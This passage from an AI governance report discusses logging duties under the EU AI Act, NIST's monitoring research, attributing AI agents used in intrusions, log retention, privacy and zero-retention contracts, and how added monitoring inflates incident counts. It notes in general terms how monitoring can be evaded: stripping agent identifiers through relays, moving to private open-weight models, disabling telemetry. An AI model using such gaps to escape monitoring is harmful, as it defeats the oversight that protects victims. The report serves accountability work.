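The EU AI Act has the most detailed logging rules for AI. Under the Act, a provider is the company that supplies an AI system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a lender or a police force. The four most relevant articles all concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

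| Article | Who | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | Build systems that can log events automatically throughout their lifetime | Delayed until 2 December 2027 for many systems |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months | Delayed in the same way |
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system, keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them | Delayed in the same way |
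| 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Not itself delayed, but of little effect until the rules on which systems are high-risk apply |

These duties should help people harmed by automated decisions. Under Article 26, a loan applicant would learn that a model was used in deciding her case. Article 12 has extra requirements for remote facial recognition, including a record of when each search took place, which database it used and who checked the match. A police force would break such a rule if it told its officers to leave searches undocumented, as one Florida department did.

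Article 72 could also prompt providers to compare many decisions, which is necessary to find a faulty lending model. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify how to analyse the data. A provider might meet its duty by tracking overall accuracy and never notice that refusals had risen in one district.

The logging rules are much less useful to the victims of intrusions. The Act mostly classes systems as high-risk based on their intended use, and intrusion isn't the intended use of a general-purpose agent. The clinic in the earlier example also didn't deploy the intruder's agent, so it has no log of what the agent did. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate monitoring obligations under the EU's code of practice, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the code also doesn't specify a method of analysis.

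GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers of frontier models must preserve. The three kinds of information that Ezell and colleagues listed would be a sensible start. A minimum retention period is just as important. With a six-month minimum, investigators would have had about four months to work out which developer to ask, counting from the complaint by the clinic's patient.

The United States has published research on monitoring, but the research imposes no duties. In 2025 a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems after release. The resulting report, AI 800-4, sets out the gaps, barriers and open questions. NIST (2026) reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring, and describes monitoring after release as crucial for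 confident and widespread use of AI.

According to a summary by the consultancy Iason, the obstacles in the report include cost, a shortage of experts, privacy, and logs scattered across systems. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, requiring any one company to keep logs would have preserved only part of the evidence.

### Identifying the agent

A victim who has logs may still not know which developer to ask. GovAI therefore recommends that policymakers require more reliable attribution of agents.

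One option is for developers to attach a signed code, like a car's number plate, to every request their agents send over the internet. The receiving computer would store the code in its ordinary logs. If those logs still existed months later, an investigator could find the code and ask the developer for the transcript, even if nobody at the receiving end had suspected an AI agent at the time. This would help organisations that keep logs but have nobody to interpret them. It wouldn't help the clinic, whose computers overwrite their logs within days.

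Identifiers are easy to lose, however. For example, requests that OpenAI's agents sent from the Modal customer's application would not have carried a code that OpenAI added to traffic leaving its own network. Criminals could remove a code in the same way by sending requests through another computer. Identifiers would therefore work best for accidents and for agents whose users have nothing to hide.

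Another option requires no code. A victim could send the time of an intrusion and the address of the affected computer to a central office, which would pass them to all the large developers. Each developer would then search its records for an agent that had contacted that address. Relays would cause fewer difficulties with this method, because the transcript may show the final target even if the request travelled through a third party. The victim would still have to notice the intrusion first.

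### Who should keep the logs

| Who keeps the logs | Whose harms become visible | Cost to a small victim | Who can suppress the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | Its own, if someone reads the logs | Storage, and staff or a contractor to read them | The victim, or an intruder who deletes the logs |
| The deployer | People affected by the deployer's decisions | None, unless it is a deployer itself | The deployer |
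| The developer | Anyone its hosted models harm, including victims who noticed nothing | None | The developer |
| A regulator | Anyone whose case appears in the data that companies must send | None | Companies that send incomplete data, or a regulator that publishes nothing |

If a law had required every small organisation to keep six months of logs, the clinic would have had evidence when the patient complained. Storage is fairly cheap, and the company that hosts the clinic's systems could provide it. But the law wouldn't have helped the clinic notice the intrusion sooner unless someone was reading the logs. Paying someone to do that would be a far greater burden for an organisation with eleven employees than for one with two thousand.

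A small organisation can also be a deployer. If the clinic used AI to rank job applicants, Article 26 would require it to monitor the system and retain any logs it controls. If the supplier runs the software, most of the logs would probably be on the supplier's computers, which would keep the clinic's costs down.

For intrusions, the developer's logs are the most useful for poorly defended victims, as Anthropic's searches showed. But the developer then holds the best evidence against itself and may keep quiet about it, as Google did until a newspaper asked. A preservation rule would make deleting this evidence illegal, though someone outside the company must also have the right to see it.

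Keeping a copy of all the logs would give the government a huge store of private conversations, which would be a serious danger in itself. Anthropic alone searched 481 million transcripts. The regulator could instead keep only a *hash* of each day's logs. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The regulator couldn't read the logs, but an investigator could later check whether the developer had altered them. NHTSA received a similar suggestion for crash reports, a "cryptographic audit ledger", and rejected it as outside the scope of an incident reporting system. A hash can't reveal events that the developer never logged, so investigators would still need to compare the logs with other records, such as network traffic.

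For intrusions, developers should probably keep the full logs, with a regulator holding the hashes and having the power to inspect. Deployers are better placed to keep logs of automated decisions because they know what happened to each applicant.

### Privacy and deleted transcripts

Full logs contain a lot of material unrelated to harm, and they may also contain data an agent stole. If an agent opened the clinic's patient files, their contents could appear in its transcript, and a developer that kept the transcript for six months would hold a second copy of the patients' records.

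Carmakers face a milder version of this conflict. Ford's customers must agree to share data before they can use BlueCruise, but they can later opt out, which removes them from Ford's telemetry, and keep the feature. One Ford programme collects data from only a limited number of randomly chosen cars. If those cars also reported airbag deployments, Ford could estimate how often BlueCruise users crash without collecting data from most drivers. This could correct an estimated crash rate, but most victims would still be missing from the record because the sample would miss most individual crashes.

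Some business customers, such as lawyers and hospitals, can have good reasons to want a contract under which the developer stores nothing. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines this arrangement, called zero data retention, with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). The two are compatible up to a point, because a computer can check a conversation as it happens without anyone keeping it afterwards.

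This approach is weak because the monitor has only one chance to flag an intrusion. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion months later only because it still had the transcript. Stored transcripts also let the company test a monitor on the PyPI intrusion and learn why the monitor flagged so little. Under zero retention, a developer can run such checks only on test data or on the transcripts of customers who allow storage.

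Zero retention could also help criminals. If a thief stole the credentials of a customer with a zero-retention contract, the developer might keep no transcript of what he did with them.

A developer could instead keep a smaller record of the time, the model version, the tools the agent used and the outside addresses it contacted, but none of the content. That would be enough to tell a victim whether an agent had connected to its computers. It would not show what the agent took, and even a list of addresses can reveal a lot about a customer's business. The record would still be far less sensitive than the full transcript, and a law could reasonably require it even where a contract forbids storing content.

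### Models without a developer's log

None of these duties covers an open-weight model that someone runs on a private computer. A law could require the developer to include telemetry, but the person running the model controls the software and can switch off the telemetry or remove an identifier just as easily.

Evidence can also come from companies that rent out computing power and from victims. These companies know who their customers are and how much computing power they use, but usually not what the customers' models are doing. A victim's own logs and decoys can record an intrusion whichever model was behind it, so small organisations still need monitoring even if every large developer keeps perfect logs.

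Strict logging might also drive careful criminals towards private models. Suppose 70 of the 100 AI intrusions in a year use models on developers' computers, and developers find half of those, or 35. If the attackers behind 30 of those 70 switch to private models and developers still find half of the rest, they will find 20. The count falls by 43%, and the logging law appears to have prevented crime, although there are still 100 intrusions.

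### Comparing counts before and after

More often, new telemetry will make counts rise because a larger share of incidents is recorded, even if no more of them occur. If NHTSA adopts the NTSB's proposal, Level 2 crash reports from makers other than Tesla could increase several times over without any change in how their cars drive. Critics might take that as proof that the technology had become more dangerous, and makers who expect that criticism have a reason to oppose the rule.

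The simplest precaution is to record how each case came to light. NHTSA's form already does this, so analysts could track driver-reported crashes separately from those that companies learn of through telemetry. Even the count of driver-reported crashes would not be perfectly stable, because a crash detected first through telemetry would no longer count as a driver's report.

A random rollout would measure the change in detection directly. Suppose a hosting company plans to switch on monitoring for 10,000 small customers and starts with a randomly chosen half. At the worked example's harm rate of 6% a year, each half suffers about 300 harms. If monitoring raises the probability of recording a harm from 3% to 30%, the unmonitored half produces 9 recorded cases and the monitored half 90. The two halves faced the same danger, so the tenfold difference must come from the monitoring. The company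 can then divide later counts by ten to compare them with earlier years.

Because one half had only nine cases, the true factor could plausibly be from about 5 to 20. If monitoring also stops some intrusions, the factor will understate the improvement in detection. But the method requires little beyond delaying monitoring for half the customers, and a company that started monitoring everyone at once couldn't use it.
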